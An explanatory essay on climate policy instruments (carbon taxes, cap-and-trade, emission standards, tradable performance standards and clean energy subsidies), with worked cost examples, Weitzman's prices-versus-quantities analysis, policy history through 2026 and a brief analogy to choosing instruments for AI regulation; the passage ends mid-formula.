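# Carbon Pricing, Regulation and Green Industrial Policy: Efficiency, Political Feasibility and the Choice of AI Risk Instruments

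## The policy instruments and where they are in use

Governments try to cut emissions of carbon dioxide (CO2) and other greenhouse gases mainly through carbon pricing, emission standards and green industrial policy. A carbon price is a charge for each tonne of CO2 that a firm or household emits. An emission standard is a legal limit on emissions, or a required share of clean technology. Green industrial policy uses subsidies, tax credits, loans and government purchases to build clean industries as well as to cut emissions. Most economists favour the carbon price, but governments have relied heavily on standards and subsidies. The people who write rules for artificial intelligence now face a related choice between market-based instruments, which make harm or risk costly but let firms decide how to reduce it, and prescriptive instruments, which specify what firms must do or achieve.

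The reason for climate policy is an externality, a cost that a producer imposes on others and does not pay. A power company that burns coal pays for the coal, the crew and the boilers, but not for the heatwaves and floods that its CO2 makes worse, mostly in other places and in later decades. Coal power therefore sells for less than its full cost, and people use too much of it. Economists call the damage from one more tonne of CO2 the social cost of carbon.

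Abatement is any action that reduces emissions, and its marginal cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne. Marginal cost usually rises as a firm cuts more, because the firm takes the cheapest measures first, and it varies a good deal between firms. Suppose a coal plant generates 3 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year and emits one tonne of CO2 per MWh, roughly the rate of a real coal plant. Better maintenance and a refitted turbine would cut 300,000 tonnes a year at $10 a tonne. Burning some gas in place of coal would cut another 600,000 at $30. Any further measure, such as capturing CO2 at the chimney, would cost at least $90 a tonne. A second, older plant of the same size is far from any gas pipeline, and even its first tonne would cost $90 to cut.

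### Five instruments at one coal plant

Under a carbon tax, the government sets the price of a tonne of emissions, and total emissions depend on how firms respond. At $40 a tonne, the owner of the first plant makes every cut that costs less than $40 and pays tax on the remaining emissions. The two cheap measures cost $21 million, and the tax on the other 2.1 million tonnes is $84 million. The total is $105 million, compared with $120 million in tax if the owner changed nothing. No official needs to know which measures are cheap. The owner's total comes to $35 per MWh, most of it tax, and the owner will pass on as much of it as the market allows. Households see the increase on their electricity bills, and the treasury has $84 million to spend or return.

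Under cap-and-trade, also called an emissions trading system, the government limits total emissions, divides the limit into allowances of one tonne each, and requires every plant to hand in an allowance for each tonne it emits. Firms may buy and sell allowances, so the market sets the price. If the price settles at $40, the first plant makes the same cuts as under the tax, while the older plant cuts nothing and buys allowances. If demand for power slumps, the allowance price falls, whereas under a tax the price would stay the same and emissions would fall instead.

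Where the money goes depends on how the government issues the allowances. An auction brings in the same revenue as a tax. If the government instead gives each plant 2.55 million allowances free, the first plant needs only 2.1 million and sells the other 450,000 to its neighbour for $18 million. Its owner still has a reason to cut emissions, because each tonne emitted uses up an allowance that could be sold for $40. Power prices can rise for the same reason, even though the firm paid nothing for its allowances.

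A plain emission standard might limit every plant to 0.85 tonnes per MWh. The first plant complies for $7.5 million, or $2.50 per MWh. The older plant must also comply, which costs $90 a tonne, or $13.50 per MWh. Both owners choose how to comply unless the standard specifies the equipment, as some do. Neither pays for its remaining emissions, so power prices rise far less than under the tax, and neither gains anything by going below 0.85. Customers eventually bear the cost, but it isn't itemized on their bills, and the government collects no revenue. Standards can also set the mix of technologies. Many US states, for example, require power suppliers to get a set share of their electricity from renewable sources.

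A tradable performance standard keeps the limit per unit of output but lets firms that emit less than the limit sell credits to firms that exceed it. With the limit at 0.85, the first plant goes down to 0.7, earns 450,000 credits and sells them to the older plant at $40 each. The same amount of money changes hands as with free allowances. But if the first plant generates one more MWh, it uses up 0.7 of an allowance, worth $28, under cap-and-trade, whereas under the tradable standard it earns 0.15 of a credit, worth $6. Producing more power therefore costs the firm less under the standard, so the power price rises less. Total emissions can grow if demand grows, because the standard doesn't cap them.

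In *How Is the US Pricing Carbon?* (Aldy, Burtraw and colleagues, 2022), the economist Dallas Burtraw argues that this muted effect on prices is both the economic weakness of tradable standards and a large part of their political appeal. Firms have a strong reason to cut the emissions from each unit they make, but customers have little reason to buy fewer units. Burtraw cites California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard, which limits the emissions per unit of energy in transport fuels. Around 2020, a credit under that standard was worth about $200 a tonne, while an allowance in the state's cap-and-trade system cost about $20. Yet each policy added roughly 20 cents to a gallon of petrol, because the fuel standard charges only for emissions above its limit.

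A clean energy subsidy pays the coal plant's competitors and imposes no charge or requirement on the plant itself. The US tax code has long offered wind farms a credit of 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adjusted for inflation, during their first ten years, and solar developers a credit worth 30% of their investment. A wind credit of $15 per MWh lets a developer who needs $45 to break even sell at $30. If the coal plant costs $35 per MWh to run, it stands idle whenever wind can meet demand. The plant emits less because it runs less, but its owner has no reason to adopt even the $10 measure. Taxpayers fund the credit through the general budget, and electricity prices, if anything, fall.

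Governments that subsidize clean power also have to decide whether to pay up front or for output. Between 2009 and 2012, US wind farms could take an up-front grant instead of a tax credit for the power they generated. Aldy and colleagues report that farms that took the grant generated about 10% less power than they would have with the credit.

| Instrument | What the government fixes | What the firm decides | Who visibly pays | Who receives money | Bill per MWh, first plant / older plant |
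|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax | Price per tonne | How much to cut, and how | Emitters, then their customers | Treasury | $35 / $40 |
| Cap-and-trade | Total emissions | How to cut, or whether to buy allowances | Emitters, then their customers | Treasury after an auction; firms if allowances are free | $35 / $40 with an auction |
| Emission standard | Emissions per unit of output, or share of clean technology | How to comply | Nobody directly; the cost sits inside prices | Nobody | $2.50 / $13.50 |
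| Tradable performance standard | Average emissions per unit of output | How to cut, whether to buy credits, how much to produce | Firms that miss the limit | Firms that beat it | $1 / $6 |
| Clean energy subsidy | Payment per unit of clean output or investment | Whether to build and claim | Taxpayers | Clean energy developers and manufacturers | None, but fewer hours of operation |

The tax, the cap and both standards each cut emissions by 900,000 tonnes across the two plants. The firms' bills differ so widely mainly because only the tax and the auction make them pay for their remaining emissions.

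### Carbon pricing in 2026

The usual count of carbon pricing policies comes from the World Bank, which includes carbon taxes and trading systems but leaves out most standards and subsidies. The World Bank's *Carbon pricing raises over $107 billion in government revenue* (2026) counts 87 policies in force, seven more than a year earlier. They cover just over 29% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, at an average price of nearly $21 a tonne. They raised more than $107 billion for governments in 2025, up from less than $30 billion in 2016. Coverage tends to be overstated, because the Bank's *State and Trends of Carbon Pricing Dashboard* does not always subtract exemptions or free allowances.

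Of the 87 policies, 47 are taxes and 40 are trading systems, but the trading systems cover about 25% of world emissions and the taxes only 4%. In April 2026, according to the World Bank's *Carbon Pricing Dashboard*, a tonne cost $170 under Norway's tax and $155 under Sweden's. Allowances cost $85 in the European Union, $55 in the United Kingdom, $29 in California and $12 in China. The United States has no federal carbon price, only state and regional ones. Clean energy subsidies made up the vast majority of federal climate policy over the three decades to 2022, as Aldy and colleagues note.

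Much of what the Bank counts as emissions trading is closer to a tradable performance standard, which puts no limit on total emissions and raises product prices only a little, than to a cap. Governments that say carbon pricing is spreading are often describing this instrument. The OECD (2025) found that 12 of 34 trading systems in 2023 set their targets per unit of production, up from two of 20 in 2018, and that those 12 accounted for 70% of all emissions under trading. India has since added another, the Carbon Credit Trading Scheme, which gives industrial firms yearly targets for emissions intensity and lets firms that beat their targets sell certificates to firms that miss them (Down To Earth, *India among biggest new carbon markets*, 2026). It covers an estimated 477 million tonnes of emissions. Japan and Viet Nam also launched trading systems, and Mauritania and Serbia introduced carbon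 taxes.

Revenue gives another sense of how lightly most of these policies press. Dividing $107 billion by the 15.6 billion tonnes that the policies cover gives about $7 a tonne, a third of the average price, because several of the largest systems charge little and give most allowances away. The EU's system alone raised nearly $49 billion. At $10 a tonne a carbon price adds about 2% to the cost of petrol, and at $100 about 15%, by the reckoning of Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions?*

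The gap between the average carbon price and the damage from emissions depends on which damage estimate is used. Tol (2024) assembled 14,884 published estimates in *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*. Their mean is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of CO2, more than five times the average carbon price. A long tail of very high estimates raises the mean. The most common estimates are between about $14 and $20 per tonne of CO2, close to what the average policy charges. However, Ritchie and Rosado find that 71% of the world's CO2 emissions have no carbon price.

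### The turns of policy since 2009

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped most of the country's emissions and let firms trade allowances. The Senate never voted on it, and its leaders gave up the attempt in July 2010. In August 2022 Congress instead passed the Inflation Reduction Act (IRA), whose climate part consists mainly of clean energy tax credits. A new Congress ended or restricted many of those credits in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act (OBBBA) of July 2025, and in 2026 the federal government also repealed its emission standards. Canada abolished its consumer fuel charge from April 2025 but kept a carbon price for industry. The end of the fuel charge was the main reason carbon tax revenue worldwide fell by 20% that year, according to H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* (2026).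 In December 2026 Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, presented a plan that favours incentives over regulation and conceded that the country would miss its 2030 target, according to Carbon Brief's *Daily Briefing* (2026). Europe kept carbon pricing, with some loosening. Changes to the EU market in July 2026 would let companies keep free permits for longer, CNA reported in *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026). In November the UK and the EU agreed to link their trading systems. *UK-EU ETS linking agreement* (2026), from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, gives a target date of 1 January 2028.

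People who look at this record take four positions. Most economists would price carbon and let firms and households find the cheapest cuts. Advocates of standards would write the limits into law, sector by sector. Advocates of green industrial policy would subsidise clean industry until it can beat fossil fuels on cost. Others would subsidise first and bring in a carbon price once clean industries have grown strong enough to defend it. They disagree about what each instrument costs per tonne, how much it has cut emissions, whether voters will accept it, and whether it survives a change of government.

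## The case for putting a price on carbon

Economists recommended charges on pollution long before anyone proposed one for CO2. In 1920, the English economist Arthur Pigou gave the idea its classic form, a tax equal to the damage from one more unit of pollution. If a tonne of emissions does $50 of damage and the tax is $50, a firm makes every cut that costs less than the damage it prevents, and no others. *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman 2018) says this approach dominated economic thinking about pollution for roughly half a century. Historians of economics are less sure of the lineage, and *A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf 2020) mentions a 30-year gap in the discussion.

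Pigou's tax is hard to set because someone has to put a money value on the damage. Baumol and Oates (1971), in *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment*, point out that the right tax equals the marginal damage after polluters have adjusted, which may be far below today's damage. The regulator therefore has to estimate that future damage in advance. In their example, a factory now does 50 cents of damage per unit of output, but would do only 20 cents once the owner had fitted whatever smoke controls were worthwhile. The right tax is 20 cents, and a tax of 50 cents would cut the smoke too far.

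Baumol and Oates gave up on the ideal tax. They proposed that a political process choose a target, such as a limit on sulphur dioxide in city air, and that the regulator raise the tax until polluters met it. John Dales, a Toronto economist who worked on the pollution of the Great Lakes, had already proposed "markets in pollution rights", an early form of cap-and-trade, in *Pollution, Property and Prices* (1968). Berta (2020), in *Efficiency Without Optimality*, finds that the inventors of both schemes doubted that economists could measure pollution damage and wanted something cheaper than the direct controls that legislators preferred. Much of the modern case for carbon pricing rests on their more modest claim that a price is the cheapest way to reach a target that somebody else has chosen.

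### Two firms and eight tonnes

Suppose that firm A's marginal cost of abatement is 10q dollars a tonne, where q is the number of tonnes it has cut, and firm B's is 30q. Cutting q tonnes then costs A a total of 5q² and B a total of 15q². The government wants 8 tonnes cut. If it makes each firm cut 4, A spends $80 and B spends $240, or $320 together. The same 8 tonnes could be cut for $60 less if A cut a fifth tonne, at a cost of $45, and B skipped its fourth, saving $105.

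Now suppose the government charges both firms $60 for every tonne they emit. A cuts until its marginal cost reaches $60, at 6 tonnes, and B does the same at 2 tonnes. The total is still 8 tonnes, but it costs $180 plus $60, or $240, a quarter less than equal cuts. The regulator doesn't need to know either firm's costs, only how much each emits. If it had started with a charge of $30, the firms would have cut 3 tonnes and 1 tonne, and the regulator would have seen that the charge was too low.

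Baumol and Oates proved the general result. Each taxed firm reduces its pollution until the marginal cost of doing so equals the tax, so marginal costs end up equal across firms and shifting reductions between them can't save money. This holds even for firms that care only about growth or sales rather than profit, provided they produce their chosen output as cheaply as they can. As evidence that the saving could be large, Baumol and Oates cited an estimate that uniform charges would have met one water-quality target for about half the cost of direct controls.

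A carbon price saves more when firms' costs of cutting emissions differ more. If A and B had identical costs, equal cuts would be cheapest and the price would save nothing. If B's marginal cost rose ten times as steeply as A's, the price would save about two-thirds of the cost of equal cuts.

Trading emission allowances produces the same cuts as a tax. Suppose each firm initially emits 10 tonnes and the government issues 12 allowances, 6 to each. Without trade, each firm has to cut 4 tonnes. But B would pay up to $105 for one more allowance, and A would sell one for anything above $45. In a competitive market the price settles at $60, and A sells two. A spends another $100 on abatement and receives $120, while B pays $120 and avoids $180 of abatement. The cuts are again 6 and 2, at a total cost of $240. If the government had given all 12 allowances to B, B would have sold 4 to A and the cuts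 would have been the same, but B would have been much richer. Weitzman recounts that David Montgomery proved this equivalence between a tax and tradable permits in 1972.

The economy as a whole saves money, but the firms may not benefit. Under the tax they also pay $720 on the 12 tonnes they still emit, which brings their combined outlay to $960, three times what equal cuts would have cost them. The $720 is a transfer to the treasury and uses up no resources, but it is still an expense for the firms.

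### Advantages beyond cheap abatement

A price also reduces the use of products that cause emissions. If a standard makes cars more efficient, each kilometre costs less to drive and people drive more, which economists call rebound. *Assessing Criticisms of Carbon Pricing* (van den Bergh and Botzen, 2024) cites a review's estimate that economy-wide rebound offsets around half or more of the energy saved. Subsidies for efficient equipment have the same weakness. A carbon price makes fuel more expensive even as cars become more efficient, and under a cap, extra driving raises the price of allowances instead of total emissions.

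The regulator also doesn't have to list the acceptable ways of cutting emissions. The simplest carbon price applies where coal, oil and gas enter the economy, in proportion to the carbon they contain. In a chapter of *Environmental and Energy Policy and the Economy* (Kotchen, Stock and Wolfram, 2020), the economist Robert Stavins estimates that a price applied there could cover up to 98% of US CO2 emissions through a few thousand companies, compared with hundreds of millions of chimneys and tailpipes. The carbon price then raises the prices of steel, cement and flights. A builder can respond by using less steel, a steelmaker by changing fuel, and an inventor by looking for a process that needs neither. Some solar panels cause much higher emissions in manufacture than others. A subsidy for installing panels ignores this difference, whereas a carbon price on the factories' energy would make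 the dirtier panels more expensive.

Carbon pricing depends on measuring emissions, which is unusually easy for CO2 from fuel. *Prices vs. Quantities* (Weitzman, 1974) gives a harder case, an open-pit mine that pollutes nearby waterways. Nobody can meter what seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether the mine has installed the required equipment.

Unlike standards and subsidies, a carbon price can raise revenue. Taxes on wages and profits discourage work and investment, so a government that uses carbon revenue to lower them recovers part of the policy's cost. Stavins cites estimates by Goulder and Hafstead that compare these tax cuts with returning a carbon tax's revenue in equal payments. Cutting payroll taxes instead lowers the net cost by 15%, cutting individual income taxes by 26%, and cutting corporate income taxes by 67%. Equal payments do more for poor households,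 however, so the cheapest use of the revenue isn't the fairest. Giving allowances away for free costs at least 8% more than a scheme with equal payments.

The remaining advantage concerns other countries. A country pays for its own emissions cuts, but most of the benefit goes abroad. *Why Are Economists So Keen to Put a Price on Carbon?* (2026) gives an example in which two identical countries can each pay 3 for a cut that is worth 2 to itself and 2 to the other. If both pay, each gains 1. But whatever the other country does, each is better off by 1 if it doesn't pay, so neither does.

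A carbon price makes this problem somewhat easier to manage, because a government can charge imports for the carbon in them at the same rate. The EU has adopted such a levy, based on the gap between its own carbon price and the exporting country's. Van den Bergh and Botzen argue that a country with technical standards would struggle to do the same, since a standard's cost per tonne is hard to determine. They also think governments can agree on a common price more easily than on a common rulebook. A border charge doesn't stop all leakage, because when some countries burn less oil, the world price falls and others burn more.

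### A tax or a cap when costs are uncertain

In the two-firm example, the regulator could keep adjusting the charge until the firms had cut 8 tonnes. In practice, a government sets a tax rate or a cap for years at a time, before it knows what abatement will cost. If costs differ from its forecast, a tax will produce more or less abatement than it expected, while a cap will produce the expected amount at a higher or lower marginal cost. Either result will be somewhat wrong, and Weitzman worked out which error is likely to be worse.

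The answer depends on two slopes. Let c be the amount by which the marginal cost of abatement rises with each extra unit cut, and let b be the amount by which the marginal benefit falls. Let s² be the variance of the cost shock, meaning the average squared error in the government's estimate of marginal cost. With straight-line curves, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

s²(c − b) / (2c²).

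The tax is better than the cap if the marginal cost curve is steeper than the marginal benefit curve, and worse if it is flatter. More uncertainty about costs makes the difference between the two instruments larger but never changes which is better. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison if it is unrelated to the uncertainty about costs, because it affects both instruments equally.

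Suppose a country expects to cut emissions by 100 million tonnes, the point at which it expects marginal cost and marginal benefit both to be $50 a tonne. Marginal cost rises by $1 for each further million tonnes, so c is 1. Costs are equally likely to turn out $20 a tonne higher or lower than expected, so s² is 400. Marginal benefit falls by only 10 cents per million tonnes, so b is 0.1. The formula gives 400 × 0.9 / 2, or $180 million in favour of the tax.

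Looking at how firms respond to each policy gives the same figure. If costs are high, firms facing a $50 tax stop after cutting 80 million tonnes. The cap makes them cut 100 million, and the last 20 million tonnes cost an average of $60 each but prevent only $51 of damage each. The cap therefore wastes $9 a tonne, or $180 million. If costs are low, firms under the tax cut 120 million tonnes, and the country gains $9 on each of the extra 20 million, which it would forgo under the cap.

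If the marginal benefit instead falls by $2 per million tonnes, so that b is 2, and everything else stays the same, the formula gives 400 × (−1) / 2, or $200 million in favour of the cap. When costs are high, the 20 million tonnes of cuts that firms skip under the tax would have cost an average of $60 a tonne and prevented $70 of damage. When costs are low, firms under the tax spend an average of $40 a tonne on extra cuts worth $30.

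CO2 looks much more like the case that favours the tax. It stays in the atmosphere for more than a century, and the damage depends on the accumulated stock, to which one year's emissions add very little. Cutting the millionth tonne this year therefore brings almost the same benefit as cutting the thousandth. In his 2018 paper, Weitzman treats b, the slope of the marginal benefit curve, as roughly zero over a regulatory period of five or ten years, and concludes that the theory strongly supports a fixed price.

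A cap is safer than a price when there is a threshold for catastrophe. Weitzman imagines an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be the efficient way to get them, but too few might come and the result would be disaster, so it's better to order the planes. Governments made a similar judgement about surgical masks in 2020, when world demand was more than ten times industrial capacity. *Why Are Economists So Keen to Put a Price on Carbon?* recounts that even market-friendly countries turned to rationing and trade controls. If warming past some point would bring down an ice sheet, the benefit of staying below that point would be very steep, so b would be large and a cap would be safer. But such a threshold would depend on the accumulated stock of carbon, which changes slowly. It therefore supports a firm limit on emissions over several decades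 more than a rigid cap for each year, and it matters most once the stock is close to the threshold.

Even without a threshold, the case for the tax has weakened. Stavins describes work by Karp and Traeger, who point out that cost shocks often come from technology and therefore last. If abatement turns out cheap today, it will probably stay cheap, so future governments will cut more, the stock will be smaller, and a tonne emitted now will do less harm. Marginal costs and marginal benefits then move together, which favours a cap. In the example that favoured the tax, the tax loses its whole advantage if each $20 shock to costs comes with a $9 shock to benefits in the same direction. Karp and Traeger find that a cap does better in many versions of their model.

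Governments can also combine features of a tax and a cap. A cap with a minimum and a maximum allowance price behaves like a tax whenever the price hits either limit. A cap that lets firms save allowances for later years, or borrow from future years, also falls between the two. Weitzman shows that where the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, this flexible cap does better than fixed annual caps but worse than a tax. Stavins concludes that these design details may matter more than the choice between a tax and a cap.

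### Objections from theory

A carbon price corrects one market failure, which is that emitters don't pay for the damage they cause, but the energy economy has others. A company that builds an early, expensive type of solar panel learns how to make it more cheaply, and its rivals learn from it. This learning spillover benefits everyone, but the carbon price rewards the company only for the emissions its own panels avoid. Private firms will therefore do too little research and early production even if the carbon price is set correctly.

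Supporters of pricing mostly accept this. Van den Bergh and Botzen want research subsidies alongside a carbon price, but argue that subsidies cannot replace it. They cite a model by Hart in which a regulator who cannot tax emissions achieves 36% of the possible benefits, while one who cannot subsidise research achieves 91%. These figures come from a single model and depend on how much firms learn from one another, which is the point in dispute.

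A carbon price also works less well in rented homes. The landlord decides whether to insulate and the tenant pays the heating bill, so the price raises the tenant's costs without giving the landlord much reason to act. Economists call this a split incentive. Stavins agrees that a rule, such as a building standard, can usefully accompany the price in this case.

He is much less keen on extra rules where the price already works. In the earlier example of firms A and B with 12 allowances, suppose the government also orders B to cut 4 tonnes. A now needs to cut only 4, the allowance price falls from $60 to $40, and the total cost goes back up to $320, but emissions don't fall any further. Under a $60 tax, the same order would reduce emissions by 2 more tonnes, for a total cut of 10, at a cost of $420. Raising the tax to $75 would achieve the same cut for $375.

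Some critics object that pricing only brings about the cheapest cuts, when eventually all emissions have to be cut. They have a point, because if the target for A and B were zero emissions, each would have to cut all 10 of its tonnes under any instrument. The total cost would be $2,000, and the freedom to choose who cuts would save nothing. Van den Bergh and Botzen reply that the order of the cuts still matters, since the expensive ones become cheaper as technology improves. Their reply holds for the decades on the way to zero, but it also makes the case for pricing depend more on what lowers the cost of technology, and for that they want subsidies too.

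Published estimates of the damage from a tonne of CO2 differ so widely that they could justify almost any carbon price. van den Bergh and Botzen concede that the optimal value is elusive and report that experts recommend a tax that rises until emissions have fallen enough, which is in effect what Baumol and Oates proposed in 1971. Changing the rate imposes costs on firms that built plants with a different price in mind. But uncertainty about damage is no reason to prefer a standard, because, as Weitzman pointed out, a regulator needs the same information to set the right quantity as to set the right price. He also saw no general reason to favour prices, and observed that big companies are free to run their divisions by internal prices but almost never do.

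The broadest reply to critics of carbon pricing is that they offer no better alternative. Van den Bergh and Botzen reviewed the published criticisms and found that nearly all were opinion or perspective pieces, and that none systematically compared pricing with the alternatives. They made their own comparison on effectiveness, cost, fairness and the ease of matching policies between countries, and found carbon pricing best on all four. They add that critics overlook studies showing that even low carbon prices cut emissions.

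The comparison is fair in one respect, since it assumes that governments implement every instrument correctly. But correct pricing means a charge on all fossil carbon where it leaves the ground or enters the country, with revenue going to households that lose out. Few governments have enacted anything like this, and many of the critics doubt that they ever will. Two of them, Mildenberger and Stokes, argue that governments must break polluters' political power before a price can do much. Van den Bergh and Botzen agree that polluters have this power, but answer that they would also use it against strict standards and bans.

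## The case for emission standards

Advocates of emission standards judge carbon pricing by the prices governments have set, rather than those economists recommend. They argue that most of these prices are too low to make anyone rebuild a power grid or a city's transport, and that even a high price changes little when people can't respond to it. Where engineers already know what should replace a dirty technology, they argue, a government can require the replacement directly. Not all the writers who make these arguments want standards, though readers often group them together.

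### What the critics of pricing claim

The best-known attack is "The Trouble with Carbon Pricing", a 2020 Boston Review essay by the political scientists Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes. The Carbon Tax Center's *The Unique Power of Carbon Taxes* (2020) reprints much of it beside a reply by the centre's director, Charles Komanoff. Mildenberger and Stokes think carbon prices stay low because the companies that would pay them have the power to weaken the policy. In California, the yearly supply of allowances had consistently exceeded emissions since 2013. Legislators tried to tighten the system in 2017, but oil and gas lobbyists stopped them, and the final law barred new regulations on the state's fossil fuel industry. When the essay appeared, only five countries had prices in the range of $40 to $80 a tonne that the World Bank considered necessary. The average price in 2026 is still only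 about half the $40 minimum.

They also doubt that such prices lead companies to invent much. A $50 carbon price would add 44 cents to a gallon of petrol and about $25 to an American's monthly driving costs. That is enough to hurt a family budget but, they argue, too little to make a company develop a new technology. They cite a study of the EU carbon market in which low-carbon patents rose by 9% at the regulated firms but by less than 1% overall.

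Some of Mildenberger and Stokes's evidence is weaker. They cite Norway's oil sector, where emissions rose by 78% between 1990 and 2017 despite one of the world's highest carbon prices. But Komanoff calculates that the country's oil and gas output rose by 68% between 1990 and 2019, so growth in production explains most of the increase. *The Immediate Case for a Carbon Price* (Majkut, 2020) summarises their proposal as heavy spending on clean technology subsidies as well as production standards for each sector.

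Rosenbloom, Markard and colleagues (2020) argue in *Why carbon pricing is not sufficient to mitigate climate change* that energy, transport and food are systems in which technologies, infrastructure, laws and habits hold one another in place. Their argument would apply even if carbon prices were high. Cities grew up around the petrol car, for instance, and raising the price of petrol doesn't shorten the distance between homes and shops. They want policies that support new technologies and force old ones into decline, including bans and phase-outs, alongside carbon pricing.

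Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, objects to pricing for another reason. "Climate policy should be about asset revaluation," says Green in *Effective climate policy targets economics, not emissions*. In her view, climate change and climate policy both destroy the value of somebody's property, and the political fight is over whose. She told Higgins (2025), in *COP30 won't tackle fossil fuel companies*, that governments should redirect the flow of money, and her main proposal is tax reform. Her argument hardly supports standards, and her complaint that governments spend their effort on measuring, reporting and trading emissions also applies to a tradable performance standard.

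The legal scholars Driesen and Mehling (2024), in *Pricing, Decarbonization, and Green New Deals*, found three claims about carbon prices in this literature: they are nearly always too low, they cut emissions disappointingly little even when high, and they bring about small improvements when the economy needs to be transformed. Driesen and Mehling agree that all three describe pricing accurately, but they find good evidence that other instruments do better only on transformation. Hardly anyone has compared the emission cuts from pricing with those from standards or subsidies. On how ambitious the policies are, they cite OECD data showing that over two decades rich countries tightened their other climate policies more than their market-based ones.

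Driesen and Mehling would keep even a low carbon tax, because it raises money and supports other policies. They are warier of cap-and-trade, since a loose cap can hinder stronger measures. They suggest that governments consider capping each polluter's emissions without letting polluters trade. Jacobin's *It's Time to Abandon Carbon Pricing* (2019) takes the unusual position that governments should drop pricing altogether.

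### Builders, drivers and old coal plants

Driesen and Mehling argue that the split incentive between landlords and tenants also applies to builders, who pay for materials and labour but not for heating the flats they build. A builder could advertise low bills, but that won't sway a buyer who plans to rent the flat out. They cite a study in which high energy prices led to more patents only for building technologies that occupants could easily change. A tenant can buy a better light bulb but can't rebuild the walls, whereas a building code applies directly to the builder.

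Drivers respond to fuel prices, within limits. From US data since 1960, Komanoff estimates that doubling the price of petrol would cut its use by at least 20%. Critics cite Sweden, where the carbon tax reached $137 a tonne in 2022 and transport emissions fell by only 4% over 15 years. The 4% fall doesn't measure the tax's effect, because emissions might have grown without it. Still, Driesen and Mehling give a plausible reason why drivers might have responded weakly. People had to get to work, and they had few clean cars to choose from and few places to charge them. Vehicle standards can make carmakers sell clean cars, and Driesen and Mehling consider them the main reason electric car production has grown. They expect Sweden's tax to have more effect once clean cars are cheap, so standards would help the tax to cut emissions.

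They also worry that a carbon price encourages spending on equipment that will soon be retired. At $40 a tonne, the owner of the coal plant described earlier would refit a turbine to save CO2 at $10 a tonne. If the plant has to close within a decade anyway, the money might be better spent on its replacement. Trading can make this worse, because a firm that could cut emissions only with an expensive new technology can buy allowances instead, and nobody gains the experience that would make the technology cheaper.

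van den Bergh and Botzen (2020), in *Low-carbon transition improbable without carbon pricing*, a reply to Rosenbloom and colleagues, answer that investors respond to the prices they expect. An owner who was sure that the carbon price would soon reach $150 would probably plan to close the plant. But few owners can be that sure. Burtraw, writing with Aldy and colleagues, argues that a price can't shape expectations if politicians regularly renegotiate it. Standards are open to the same objection, as the US repeal of 2026 demonstrated.

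### How much choice a standard leaves

A technology mandate specifies the equipment firms must use. A regulator might order every coal plant to fit a particular kind of turbine, and owners would have to comply or close. Mandates suit pollution that inspectors can't measure, such as the seepage from Weitzman's open-pit mine, and cases where one replacement is clearly best. But they give firms no reason to look for anything better, and if the regulator picks the wrong equipment, the whole industry has to install it. A ban is less restrictive because it rules out one technology and lets buyers choose among the rest, as when governments phased out incandescent bulbs.

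A performance standard, such as the earlier limit of 0.85 tonnes per MWh, specifies only the result. Driesen and Mehling dislike the economists' label "command and control" because it suggests that regulators always choose the equipment. Some performance standards apply to an average. US fuel economy rules, for example, set a target for a manufacturer's whole fleet, so a company can sell pickups that use a lot of fuel if it also sells enough small cars.

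A tradable performance standard lets firms buy and sell credits, so an industry has to meet the standard only on average. The renewable energy requirements of many US states leave electricity suppliers somewhat less choice, because the state decides which technologies count. Suppliers can still choose between wind and solar, and can usually buy certificates instead of renewable power.

Many economists accept flexible standards as a substitute for a carbon price. Critics who want governments to require a known technology are asking for something quite different. *We Must Price Carbon Emissions* says its author advised Gordon Campbell, then premier of British Columbia, to begin with flexible regulations because they were less politically risky than a carbon tax. Campbell adopted both the regulations and the tax.

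### Coal, gas and wind under a tradable standard

Suppose a tradable standard allows 0.5 tonnes of CO2 per MWh, and credits cost $40 a tonne. A coal plant that emits 1.0 tonne per MWh has to buy half a credit for each MWh, which costs $20. A gas plant that emits 0.4 tonnes earns a tenth of a credit, worth $4. A wind farm emits nothing and earns half a credit, worth $20. A carbon price of $40 a tonne would instead charge the coal plant $40 per MWh, the gas plant $16 and the wind farm nothing.

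| Plant | Tonnes per MWh | Tradable standard, per MWh | Carbon price, per MWh | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1.0 | Pays $20 | Pays $40 | $20 |
| Gas | 0.4 | Earns $4 | Pays $16 | $20 |
| Wind | 0 | Earns $20 | Pays nothing | $20 |

Either policy puts coal at a $24 per MWh disadvantage to gas, and gas at a $16 disadvantage to wind. A company deciding which plant to run or build therefore has the same incentive to choose the cleaner one. The only difference is that every plant is $20 per MWh better off under the standard, so the standard is in effect a carbon price plus a subsidy of that amount.

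The industry as a whole pays nothing. If 40% of its power comes from coal, 25% from gas and 35% from wind, its emissions average exactly 0.5 tonnes per MWh. For every 100 MWh, the coal plants pay $800, of which $100 goes to the gas plants and $700 to the wind farms. With the same mix of plants, a carbon price would raise $2,000 for the treasury.

The standard gives buyers less incentive to save electricity than the carbon price does. Suppose the coal plant costs $35 per MWh to run and sets the market price. Power then sells for $55 under the standard and $75 under the carbon price. A factory that could save electricity for $65 per MWh by fitting better motors would do so only under the carbon price. Yet each MWh it saved would avoid $35 of running costs and a tonne of CO2, so the net cost would be $30 a tonne, less than generators pay for credits. Adding a tax of $20 per MWh on electricity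 to the standard would restore the missing incentive and reproduce the carbon price exactly.

How much this matters depends on how customers respond to price. If they would use the same amount of power at any price, the standard loses nothing. In parts of the United States electricity is already too expensive, because utilities recover the cost of their grids through the price of each unit. Meredith Fowlie, another of Aldy's co-authors, reports that Californian households pay two to three times what an extra unit costs society, including damage from pollution and carbon. Raising the price further would discourage them from switching to electric heating and cars. In such places the standard's smaller effect on prices is an advantage, although Fowlie would rather reform electricity rates.

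### Why a standard can raise emissions

The subsidy hidden in a tradable standard can, in principle, increase emissions. Holland, Hughes and Knittel (2009) worked this out for low-carbon fuel standards like California's. In their model, each fuel sells for its marginal production cost plus

λ(β − σ),

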